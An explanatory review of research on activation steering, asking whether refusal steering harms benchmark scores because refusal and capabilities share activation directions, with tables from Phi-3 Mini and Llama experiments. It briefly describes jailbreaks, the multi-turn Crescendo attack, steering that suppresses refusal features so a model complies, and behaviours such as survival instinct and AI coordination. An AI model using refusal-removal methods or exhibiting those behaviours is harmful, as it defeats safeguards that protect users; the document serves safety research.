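# Does activation steering damage capabilities because they share a subspace with the behaviour it targets?

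## What is activation steering, and what would it mean for a behaviour and a capability to share a subspace?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it or changing the user's prompt. Suppose a developer wants a chat model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. She finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and strengthens it on every input. The model refuses more, but her usual tests show that it has become worse at school arithmetic, although it still tries to answer the questions. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model whose arithmetic score fell by more than half under the stronger of the paper's two main settings. One explanation is that refusal and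 arithmetic use some of the same internal directions, so changing one also changes the other. If every direction that produces refusal is shared in this way, the developer can't steer the model to refuse more without damaging its arithmetic, but if some aren't, a more precise edit might avoid the damage.

In this literature, a capability usually means a score on a public test set, often MMLU, GSM8K or TruthfulQA. MMLU tests general knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to law, history and philosophy. GSM8K tests mathematical reasoning with about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully where people tend to repeat a popular misconception. A falling score on any of them shows that something has gone wrong but doesn't identify the cause, because a model that has lost its arithmetic can get the same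 score as one that has stopped giving answers in a form the marking script accepts.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each one. An activation is a list of numbers. One can also picture it as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering on four open models, one of which, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer in two lines:

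x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, works on each token separately. Each component takes the activation as input and adds its output to it instead of overwriting it, which is the detail that matters most for steering. The running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

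An edit at layer 10 therefore stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer, including those that do arithmetic, receives the edited activation as input. Refusal and arithmetic share a space in the weak sense that both are represented in the same 4,096 numbers. The dispute is over whether they use the same directions within that space.

### Three ways to edit an activation

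Write h for an activation and v for a steering vector of length 1. The simplest edit adds the vector:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it. α alone doesn't show how large the edit is relative to the activations, because activations can be much longer in one layer or model than in another. Raj therefore divides the length of the edit by the average length of an unsteered activation at the same layer. A value of 0.1 means the edit is a tenth as long as that average.

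Directional ablation removes the direction instead:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Here v·h is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. It gives the amount of h that lies along v. Subtracting that amount leaves nothing along v. Arditi and colleagues add their refusal vector at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and every token, so that no later layer can write the direction back in. They also show that a permanent change to the model's weights has exactly the same effect as this ablation.

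The third edit goes through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. O'Brien and colleagues trained one for Phi-3 Mini with 24,576 units, or features, of which the network uses 32 for any one activation. To clamp a feature, they encode the activation, overwrite the feature's value z with a fixed number c, decode the result, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct in the first place. In the usual design the decoder is linear, and then the whole procedure comes down to

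h′ = h + (c − z)d

where d is the direction that belongs to the feature. So clamping is addition with a strength that varies from input to input, and it varies in an awkward way. On a harmful prompt a refusal feature may already be active, and the clamp only has to top it up. On an arithmetic problem z should be close to zero, and the edit arrives at full strength.

A toy example with three numbers instead of 4,096 illustrates the edits. Let h = (2, 3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding v with α = 2 gives (3.2, 3, 2.6). The length of h is about 3.7, so if h is typical of its layer, the relative strength is 2/3.7, or a little over half. Ablation subtracts 2v, because v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and leaves (0.8, 3, −0.6). If v is also the direction of an SAE feature with a current value of 0.5, clamping that feature to 2.5 adds 2v, which gives the same result as the addition.

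### Where a steering vector comes from

Researchers usually build a steering vector by comparing examples. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method Raj studies, each example is a prompt with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. CAA subtracts the activation at the second answer from the activation at the first, averages the differences over all the pairs (275 for refusal in Raj's case), and rescales the average to get the steering vector.

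Averaging keeps what the differences have in common. Suppose two pairs give the differences (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.3, 0.7). The middle entries cancel, and the average is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the v of the toy case. But averaging also keeps anything besides refusal that differs in the same way in every pair. If the refusing answers are also shorter or more formal, the vector will include shortness and formality too. This is one way a "refusal" vector could include something that arithmetic uses.

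Arditi and colleagues compare requests instead of answers. They take the mean activation on 128 harmful instructions and subtract the mean on 128 harmless ones, at each layer and each token position after the instruction. From these candidates they keep the vector that best suppresses refusal when they ablate it and best produces refusal when they add it. They exclude vectors that otherwise change the model too much, so their selection already limits side effects to some extent.

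A behaviour may need more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) stacks the individual differences into a matrix and extracts several directions from it, such as those along which the differences vary most. The additive edit then has a separate strength for each direction, and ablation removes the part of the activation that lies in the subspace they span.

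### Subspaces and the angles between them

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two different directions give a plane. In the toy space, if arithmetic problems change only the first two numbers of the activation, then the activations for arithmetic vary within the plane of all vectors of the form (a, b, 0), which we'll call the floor.

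The angle between v and its projection on the floor measures how close v is to the floor. The projection is the point directly below the tip of v, (0.6, 0, 0). The cosine of the angle between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. Scaled to length 1, the projection is (1, 0, 0), and its dot product with v is 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. This is the principal angle between the line and the plane, the smallest angle that v makes with any direction in the floor.

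Two planes have two principal angles. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each plane. The second is the angle between the closest pair among the directions orthogonal to the first pair. For example, the floor and the plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) share the direction (1, 0, 0), so their first angle is zero. The next closest pair is (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6, so the second angle is again 53 degrees.

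Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, turn the angles into one score by averaging their squared cosines. The line v and the floor score 0.6², or 0.36. The two planes score (1 + 0.36)/2, or 0.68. For subspaces of the same dimension, the score runs from 0 if they are orthogonal to 1 if they are identical. If the dimensions differ, the formula uses only as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions, so a line inside a plane scores 1 even though most of the plane lies outside the line.

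Three dimensions also give a misleading sense of what counts as a large overlap. Two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space must share a line, so their overlap is always at least 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, two random planes have an average overlap of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, and Sharma and colleagues measured this value for random planes in Llama 3 8B. An overlap of 0.05 would look negligible, but it is a hundred times the chance level in that model.

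### Why to expect some overlap

A model seems to need more concepts than it has dimensions, but a 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 orthogonal directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely active, by using directions that are not fully orthogonal. For example, five features in a two-dimensional space form a pentagon, where neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31. Storing features this way is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

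The harm from packing features into a shared subspace depends on how often they are active together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is active and the other is not, from simultaneous interference, where both are. Toy networks tolerate a good deal of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference. If two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, simultaneous interference occurs on one input in 10,000, which is rare enough to ignore. Steering along one of them on every input raises that to one input in 100, a hundred times as often as in the unsteered model. This is an inference from the toy results, and nobody has shown that it is what harms large models, but it explains why packing that does little harm in normal use might do more under steering.

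However, superposition does not predict that any particular overlap will be large. O'Brien and colleagues' autoencoder has eight features for each dimension of the activation, which makes 24,576 directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. (They chose the eightfold ratio, so 24,576 is not a count of the concepts in Phi-3 Mini.) These directions cannot all be orthogonal, but the Welch bound, a standard result from coding theory, requires only that some pair have a cosine of at least about 0.017, which is within one degree of a right angle. A model can pack its directions less evenly than that, as the pentagon does. Still, if a refusal vector shared a third of its length with the directions for arithmetic, lack of room would be a poor explanation. It would be more natural to suspect that the two partly encode the same thing, or that the vector had picked up something besides refusal.

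### What "sharing a subspace" can mean

Researchers suggested that skills share activations at about the same time as they found evidence that steering harms those skills. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) reasoned in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* that coding probably uses much the same activations as a model's other skills, so weakening one should weaken the rest. In the same passage, they offered a rival explanation that doesn't depend on shared activations. Far more places in activation space give worse predictions than give better ones, so almost any departure from the usual activations should do harm. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that refusal features may be more deeply "entangled" with general capabilities than researchers had thought, but "entangled" can refer to at least three different claims.

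The weakest form of sharing is representational overlap, where the behaviour's subspace and the capability's point partly the same way, as measured by the score above. This overlap describes where activations vary, but not what the rest of the model does with that variation.

Functional overlap is the claim that moving an activation along the behaviour's direction changes what the computation behind the capability reads. The toy space can show how one kind of overlap occurs without the other. Suppose a later layer does arithmetic by reading a single weighted sum of the three numbers. The floor is still the plane in which arithmetic problems move the activation. Each row of the table shows a push of length 2.

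| Direction of the push | What the arithmetic layer reads | Overlap with the floor | Change in what it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | the first number | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | the second number | 0.36 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | the second number plus half the third | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same geometry and opposite results. In the second, the first number varies from one arithmetic problem to the next (perhaps with the problem's length), but the layer that does the sum doesn't use it, so the push doesn't change the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes such directions in real networks as causally disconnected, meaning that activations vary along them but the next set of weights multiplies that variation by zero. In a real model the protection is only approximate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a direction orthogonal to the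 readout is disconnected "to first order", that is, for small edits, and steering edits are not always small.

The third row is the reverse case, and it is more troubling for predicting damage from angles. Arithmetic problems never move the third number, so a subspace estimated from them will not contain it, even though the arithmetic layer reads it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls directions like this dormant, because they barely vary in normal use but affect the output when pushed. *Whose Effect Is It?* describes an experiment in which a single constructed direction opened a pathway that the network does not normally use. Copying activations from one run to another along that direction alone cut the gap between two candidate answers' scores by 46.7%, while copying the whole activation gave −8% on the same measure.

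Functional overlap also does not always mean damage, because a reading that moves from 2 to 3.2 may still lead to the right answer. Raj records the cosine between two behaviour vectors and, separately, steers with one and measures the other behaviour. The cosine is only a modest predictor of the change in the other behaviour.

Containment is the strongest claim, that every direction that produces the behaviour lies inside the subspace the capability needs. Suppose that arithmetic depends on both of the first two numbers, and so needs the whole floor. The vector v has a part in the floor, (0.6, 0, 0), and an upright part, (0, 0, 0.8). A developer could drop the first part and steer with the second. If the layers that produce refusal respond to the third number, she still gets refusals and arithmetic is unaffected. If they respond only to the first number, the upright part has no effect, and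 any push strong enough to cause a refusal must also change a number that arithmetic depends on. In both cases v extends outside the floor, as any direction can if a component with no effect is added to it. Containment therefore requires only that the part of a direction that produces the behaviour lie inside the capability's subspace.

The first two claims are about a particular vector, so we can test them on that vector. Containment is a claim about every direction that produces the behaviour. Finding a hundred refusal vectors that all hurt arithmetic would not establish it, because a single vector that produced refusal without hurting arithmetic would refute it.

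## What did the refusal experiment that raised the question find?

The suggestion that refusal is entangled with a model's other abilities comes from an experiment that O'Brien and colleagues released in November 2024 and revised in 2025. They wanted to protect a chat model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. They got the model to refuse more of these prompts, but its scores fell on all three capability benchmarks. The experiment is good evidence of damage but much weaker evidence about the cause, and one of its own controls counts against the explanation in the paper's abstract.

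### One refusal, 52 candidate features

The team trained its SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, using about two billion tokens of text, mostly from the web. They had trained others at every sixth layer and chose this one because it reconstructed activations with far less error, not because of how cleanly the layer represents refusal.

To find refusal features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and noted which features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. There were 52. They clamped each one to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless requests that includes many disguised as something else. Thirteen features raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts above the unsteered 58%, some by less than a percentage point. Feature 22373 raised it the most, to 97%, and became the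 subject of the main experiment. (The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the main results, which flatters the feature a little, but the gain is too large for this to matter much.)

They clamped Feature 22373 to 10 or 12 for the main experiment, because outputs mostly began to change only above 10. The clamp stayed on for every token of every prompt, including benchmark questions. These values are in the autoencoder's units, so we can't compare them with steering strengths in other experiments.

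### What the extra refusals cost

The table compares the two clamp values with the unsteered model and with two other ways of making it refuse more, a system prompt and attention steering. The system prompt told the model to be responsible and to stop engaging with users who kept rephrasing a request to get past its safety instructions. Attention steering used the same prompt and also made 64 of the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, attend more to that prompt. XSTest contains safe requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

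| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.33% | 6.03% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 67.20% | 83.50% |
| Attention steering | 91.60% | 56.40% | 71.50% | 56.30% | 63.80% | 69.10% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 60.11% | 69.98% |
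| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increases refusal of unsafe prompts by about 5 points but lowers the GSM8K score by 34 points.

Steering also increases over-refusal enough to change what the safety gain means. The unsteered model refuses unsafe WildGuard prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. This gap is 50 points with the feature at 10 and 28 points with it at 12. The steered model refuses more safe and unsafe prompts, but is no better at telling them apart.

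The system prompt barely lowers scores on the capability tests. It does make the model refuse more of the safe XSTest prompts than either clamp does, and it adds only 11 points of refusal on WildGuard. Still, the result shows that a model can become much more prone to refuse harmless requests and still do arithmetic. This doesn't count against containment, because a system prompt works through the model's reading of each request, so a question about planting trees may never push the activations towards refusal.

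O'Brien and colleagues also tried Crescendo, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Its average success rate fell from 56% to 33% with the feature clamped to 12, and to 29% with the system prompt. These figures deserve little weight, because when the team ran the system prompt again as the baseline for its attention experiments, the attack succeeded 71% of the time. They attribute such discrepancies to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

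Attention steering adds no chosen direction to the residual stream, yet it produces about as many refusals of unsafe prompts as the clamp at 10 and loses about as much on MMLU and GSM8K. When the team chose attention heads to preserve performance on a multiple-choice test, most of the capability loss disappeared, but so did most of the benefit, with refusals at 70.8% compared with 69.5% for the system prompt alone. Containment would produce this pattern, but so would choosing heads that have very little effect on these tests, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

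### What kind of failure was it?

The researchers looked for refusals in the steered model's answers to all three benchmarks and found none, so refusal doesn't seem to explain its worse performance.

MMLU scores fell in mathematics as well as in sensitive subjects such as history and law, where a question about a massacre might trigger a refusal. The drops in mathematics look small, from 50.79% to 37.30% in elementary mathematics and from 37.04% to 28.89% in high-school mathematics, partly because Phi-3 Mini scored poorly on these questions even without steering. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The steered model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in elementary mathematics and two-thirds in high-school mathematics. It lost nearly all of it in high-school world history, where its score fell from 81.43% to 27.00%.

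The autoencoder itself causes little of this damage. Adding back its reconstruction error should leave the activation unchanged when no feature is clamped. When the researchers ran the benchmarks with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place and no steering, MMLU fell slightly to 66.46% and GSM8K rose to 85.67%.

The MMLU result is harder to interpret because the steered model chose C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers are spread about evenly over the four. The model may have lost the relevant knowledge and defaulted to one letter, or it may have kept the knowledge while the clamp disturbed the step that turns an answer into a letter. The published GSM8K examples don't settle which explanation is right, because they show only a final number, such as 270 where the right answer is 30, without the working that led to it.

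### The philosophy control

A fall in arithmetic performance after amplifying refusal is weak evidence about refusal unless amplifying something else does less harm. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by amplifying Feature 216, which they had found in the same Molotov refusal. From reading the outputs, they took it to represent Western philosophy and related topics. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the amplified model credited the Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". It brought up Kant in response to a question about cancelling a mobile subscription. It still answered some questions correctly, such as placing the headquarters of the United Nations in New York.

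Amplifying the philosophy feature could reduce benchmark accuracy more than amplifying the refusal feature. The team concluded that the losses reflected the limits of current feature steering in general and were not clearly a trade-off between safety and capabilities.

This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's suggestion that refusal and capabilities are entangled. If refusal had a special tie to capabilities, steering with a philosophy feature should have done less damage than steering with the refusal feature, but it sometimes did more. The data instead support the narrower conclusion about feature steering.

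The control doesn't rule out shared directions altogether, because philosophy and refusal could both overlap with whatever the model uses for arithmetic. Or van der Weij and colleagues could be right that almost any steering of this size does harm. Distinguishing these explanations would require at least steering with a random vector of the same length and testing whether the computation behind arithmetic reads from Feature 22373. The experiment didn't measure subspaces, and the researchers call their observations "entirely phenomenological".

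The control, Feature 216, isn't neutral with respect to refusal. In the search over 52 features, clamping it cut refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from about 6% to 30%. The sample outputs suggest that the model may have been going off topic rather than becoming more or less willing to help, though this is only a guess. A model that answers a request for counterfeiting instructions with an essay on trust and the nature of money hasn't refused, and a judge could easily count a digression on Kant as declining to help with a phone contract.

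It is also only one feature, and features differ a good deal in how much steering them disturbs others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four small or mid-sized models and counted how many other features changed each time. Statistics computed before any steering partly predicted which features would have the most side effects. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how close other features' directions were to the feature's own, which fits with interference, but different statistics did best in the other models. Duan steered only weakly and ran no capability benchmarks, so we can't use the results to judge how unusual Feature 22373 or Feature 216 is. But they show that a comparison between one refusal feature and one philosophy feature could have gone either way by luck.

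O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing for shared use when they multiplied Feature 22373's existing value on each prompt instead of fixing it. Multiplying zero gives zero, so any effect on a benchmark means the autoencoder detected at least a trace of the feature there. A factor of 100 left MMLU at 67.73% and GSM8K at 82.41%, both close to the unsteered scores. A factor of 500 lowered them to 1.80% and 31.08%. The team took this as a sign that the feature is present in ordinary benchmark questions. But a signal that can be multiplied by 100 with hardly any effect must be very faint, and superposition should leave faint traces of many features on almost any input, so finding a trace doesn't show that the model uses the feature to do arithmetic.

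### The same behaviour at different prices

The search found a second strong refusal feature, 20528. Clamping it to 12 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 79.10% and of safe ones to 19.47%, a gap of about 60 points, which is wider than in the unsteered model. GSM8K fell only to 76.88%, although MMLU fell to 57.51%. The team described the two features as performing similarly and chose 22373 for their headline results because it produced more refusals, but in their results it was clearly less selective between unsafe and safe prompts than 20528.

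They then repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again at layer six, and found two refusal features. The clamp values are much lower than in Phi-3 Mini, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because each model's autoencoder has its own units.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
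| Unsteered | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 68.71% | 78.85% |
| Feature 28305 at 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 68.97% | 81.43% |
| Feature 28305 at 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% | 63.38% | 67.26% | 76.57% |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.53% | 7.94% | 62.00% | 52.82% | 38.89% |
| Feature 28305 at 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 60.25% | 7.05% |

The replication confirms that enough steering severely lowers benchmark scores in a second model. Feature 28305 at 2.0 and Feature 22992 at 2.5 produce exactly the same refusal rate on unsafe prompts and nearly the same rate on safe ones, yet one leaves the GSM8K score at 76.57% and the other cuts it to 38.89%. The damage to arithmetic therefore depends on the direction that produces the refusal, or on the size of the push that each direction needs, and not just on the amount of refusal.

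Feature 28305 does not clearly refute containment, because a convincing counterexample would leave the model's arithmetic intact even at strengths that reliably produce refusal. At a strength of 1.5, the feature adds 13 points of refusal and GSM8K accuracy rises slightly, though that rise could be noise. At 3.0, GSM8K accuracy falls to 7%, so the direction, or at least a large enough move along it, affects something the model needs for these problems. At lower strengths the model may tolerate the disturbance.

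The GSM8K collapse at 3.0 is also odd because MMLU is still at 53%. One possible reason is that GSM8K requires several lines of working, and the clamp acts on every token, while MMLU requires only a single letter. At higher clamp values, the scores stop measuring knowledge. Clamping feature 22992 at 6.0 gives 3.69% on MMLU, far below chance, and 0.00% on TruthfulQA, which the researchers ran as true-or-false questions. The model had almost certainly stopped producing answers that the marking script could read.

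### Would a larger autoencoder have done better?

Both models date from 2024, and the larger has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies now sell. In both, the edit is made at an early layer and passes through about 25 more before it reaches the output. O'Brien and colleagues also say that their autoencoder was small. One with more features might split "refusal" into finer parts, some less harmful to amplify, or a good result might require steering several features at once. They also found that steering only on prompts a classifier flagged as unsafe removed most of the benchmark losses, but this doesn't explain why steering causes them.

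Nobody seems to have repeated the Phi-3 Mini experiment with a larger autoencoder. In the nearest later work, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with the same eight features per dimension, and for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 32. For each harmful prompt, they selected 20 features from across the layers, starting from those most closely aligned with the model's refusal direction, and gave them negative values so that the model would comply. They report only minor drops in reasoning, except for Llama on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

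The two experiments differ in too many ways for the milder losses Yeo and colleagues found to count as a failure to replicate. They tested capabilities while suppressing refusal, and suppressing a feature may not mirror amplifying it. They also multiplied each feature's current value instead of fixing it, so they barely edited the model's processing of a maths problem that didn't activate the refusal features, whereas a clamp would still have changed it. They worked at many layers, and the best single refusal direction for Llama was at layer 11, while the earlier team had steered the same model at layer six. Any of these differences could explain the milder losses, as could the finer features used for Gemma.

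Duan increased the size of the autoencoder in Llama 3.1 8B from about 32,000 features to about 128,000, holding everything else fixed. Side effects were still partly predictable with the larger autoencoder, but choosing features predicted to have few side effects helped less consistently. The comparison concerned prediction and did not test refusal or arithmetic, so it does not directly support the hope that a larger autoencoder would provide a harmless refusal feature.

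## How much else changes when a model is steered?

O'Brien and colleagues steered two small models with a handful of refusal features, so the capability losses they found may be unusually large. In earlier work, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced CAA in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024) and reported only small losses on general benchmarks. Arditi and colleagues found similar results when they ablated the refusal direction, although scores fell more on TruthfulQA than on other tests. Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering, which tried to reduce social bias, found that the model stayed usable within a moderate range of steering strengths but lost capabilities beyond it.

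Many researchers haven't tested whether steering a model damages its capabilities. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. For three of them, the original researchers measured performance on capability benchmarks. For five, they checked only that the steered text was still coherent, and for the other four they checked neither.

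### Steering within a loss budget

Raj ran the most systematic test of CAA's side effects. It covers four models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct) and seven behaviours: refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each test question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Raj measures success by how much steering moves the model's probability for that answer in the intended direction.

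For each behaviour, Raj first picked the layer where adding and subtracting the vector had the largest combined effect, without looking at capabilities. Raj then tried four strengths in each direction at that layer and ran three benchmarks at each strength: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage. Raj limited the drop on any benchmark to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and kept the strength that changed the behaviour most within that limit. If no strength within the limit was useful, Raj left the model unsteered.

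An edit meets the budget only if the largest loss in the 95% confidence interval is within it. If measured accuracy falls by 0.5 points and the interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.2, the edit exceeds the 1-point budget but meets the 3-point one.

Raj then tested the chosen layer and strength, unchanged, on new questions. The new questions matter because the best of several noisy results is usually best partly by luck. A setting passed only if the behavioural gain was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the allowed limits. If it failed, Raj did not choose another.

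Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations for each budget. With the 1-point budget, 32 combinations stayed unsteered, and only 9 of the other 24 had a usable setting. With the 3-point budget, 40 of 55 had one, and with the 5-point budget, 43 of 56 did. The share of all 56 combinations with a usable setting therefore rose from 16% to 71% and then to 77%.

Capability loss, rather than weak steering, ruled out most settings under the tightest budget. The behavioural gain held up in 23 of the 24 steered cases, but the benchmarks stayed within budget in only 9. Raj acknowledges that some of those failures could be noise. Suppose an edit changes whether the model gets the right answer on 5% of 1,500 questions, half of them for the better. Accuracy would not change on average, but the lower end of the interval for that change would be about a point below zero. The edit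 would therefore fail a 1-point budget about half the time on a single benchmark, and it has to pass three. The low survival rate shows that a loss under one point is hard to guarantee, but it doesn't show that CAA usually causes a larger one.

The behavioural gains were also modest. Across the 109 distinct edits that Raj selected, steering moved the probability of the target answer by an average of about 12 percentage points on both the old and the new questions. The benchmark closest to exceeding the budget also varied by model. It was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag in the other three. If steering damaged one general ability that all these tests rely on, we might expect scores on the same test to fall first in every model, though the variation could also arise because models differ in how close they are to getting each question wrong.

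### Losses outside the budget

Raj also tested the edits chosen under the 3-point budget on two tasks not used to choose them. GSM8K scores fell by 10.24 percentage points on average, more than three times the loss the budget allowed on the protected benchmarks.

Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, so each question is worth about 1.6 points and the average loss is six or seven questions. Only 14 of the 56 conditions had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Averaging over all 56 cancels some of the random error, so the average is more convincing than most of the individual results. However, each model's 14 conditions are compared with a single unsteered score on the same 64 questions. If that score was high by chance, all 14 of that model's losses would look too large.

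The second task was to predict the next word in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty, and is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. It rose by 6.63% on average. With 32,768 predictions per model, this measurement is much more precise than the GSM8K score. It also follows steering strength more closely, with a rank correlation between relative strength and damage of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for GSM8K. But some rise in perplexity is expected even if the model hasn't lost any ability, because a model pushed towards refusal or flattery will be worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles, which contain little of either.

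Steering was also less reliable on free-form answers. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, score the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering hallucination in either direction raised the hallucination score. Some of the gains on two-option questions therefore didn't carry over to ordinary use, although the side effects might.

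Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to stop writing. With negative refusal steering, 7 of its 24 answers were still going after 4,096 tokens, and so were 5 of 24 with positive hallucination steering. Raj found no such failures in the other models. The steering settings had been chosen to protect scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but none of those tests requires the model to finish an answer.

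### What the controls can and cannot establish

A steering vector might change behaviour only because it disturbs the model. Raj tested this by comparing each of the 109 edits with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each kind.

The first control is a random direction with the same length as the CAA vector. The second is computed from the same example pairs as the CAA vector, but with the answers swapped in a random half of them, so that it no longer represents the behaviour. The third is a random direction that Raj adjusted until it caused as much disruption as the CAA vector, to within 10%. Raj measured disruption as the change in the model's next-word probabilities on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours.

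On average, the real vectors moved the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points, and each kind of control moved it by less than half a point. Some controls had large effects, but in both directions, so they cancelled in the average. The swapped-label vectors came closest to matching the real ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real vector clearly outperformed random vectors of the same length at 91% of settings, but swapped-label vectors at only 53%. One reason may be that randomly swapping labels rarely cancels the behaviour completely, and rescaling the vector to its original length then amplifies what is left.

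These results show that the behavioural gain depends on the direction. They don't show whether the capability loss does too, because Raj reports the control vectors' effect on the target behaviour but not on benchmark scores. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment also lacked a benchmark comparison with random vectors. If random vectors of the same length lowered GSM8K scores just as much, steering less strongly would be a more promising remedy than choosing a different direction.

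The control matched for disruption can't settle this either. Raj adjusted the random vectors until they changed unrelated predictions as much as the CAA vectors did, so the two are designed to be equally harmful by that measure. It would help to know the random vectors' lengths. If they had to be much longer than the CAA vectors, that would suggest that the CAA vectors are unusually disruptive for their length.

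### How the loss grows with strength

Two experiments on moral judgement measured capabilities over a range of steering strengths, and both found settings with almost no loss on MMLU. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave models dilemmas in which breaking a rule would help someone. They then added context that makes people more willing to break it: the good consequences of doing so (consequentialist), a vivid account of suffering (emotional), or a family tie to the victim (relational). Their steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the average difference between its activations with and without the context, with extra weight on dilemmas where the context had changed the model's answer most. A strength of 1 adds this vector once. They then rescaled the edited activation to its original length, so steering changed only its direction.

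| Strength | MMLU, consequentialist vector | MMLU, emotional vector | MMLU, relational vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 67.7% | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| −2 | 68.4% | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| 0 | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 67.8% | 66.9% | 67.0% |

Up to a strength of 2 in either direction, the largest loss is one point. Low strengths also change the behaviour less, so it is more useful to compare losses for a given change in behaviour. Consequentialist context made the model about 8.9 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and each unit of negative steering reduced that increase by about 2.2 points. Cancelling the effect therefore takes a strength of about −4, which lowers MMLU by 0.7 points. Cancelling the relational effect takes about −3.4 and lowers MMLU by 1.5 to 2 points. For the same result, one vector can therefore reduce MMLU two or three times as much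 as another of the same kind, built the same way in the same model.

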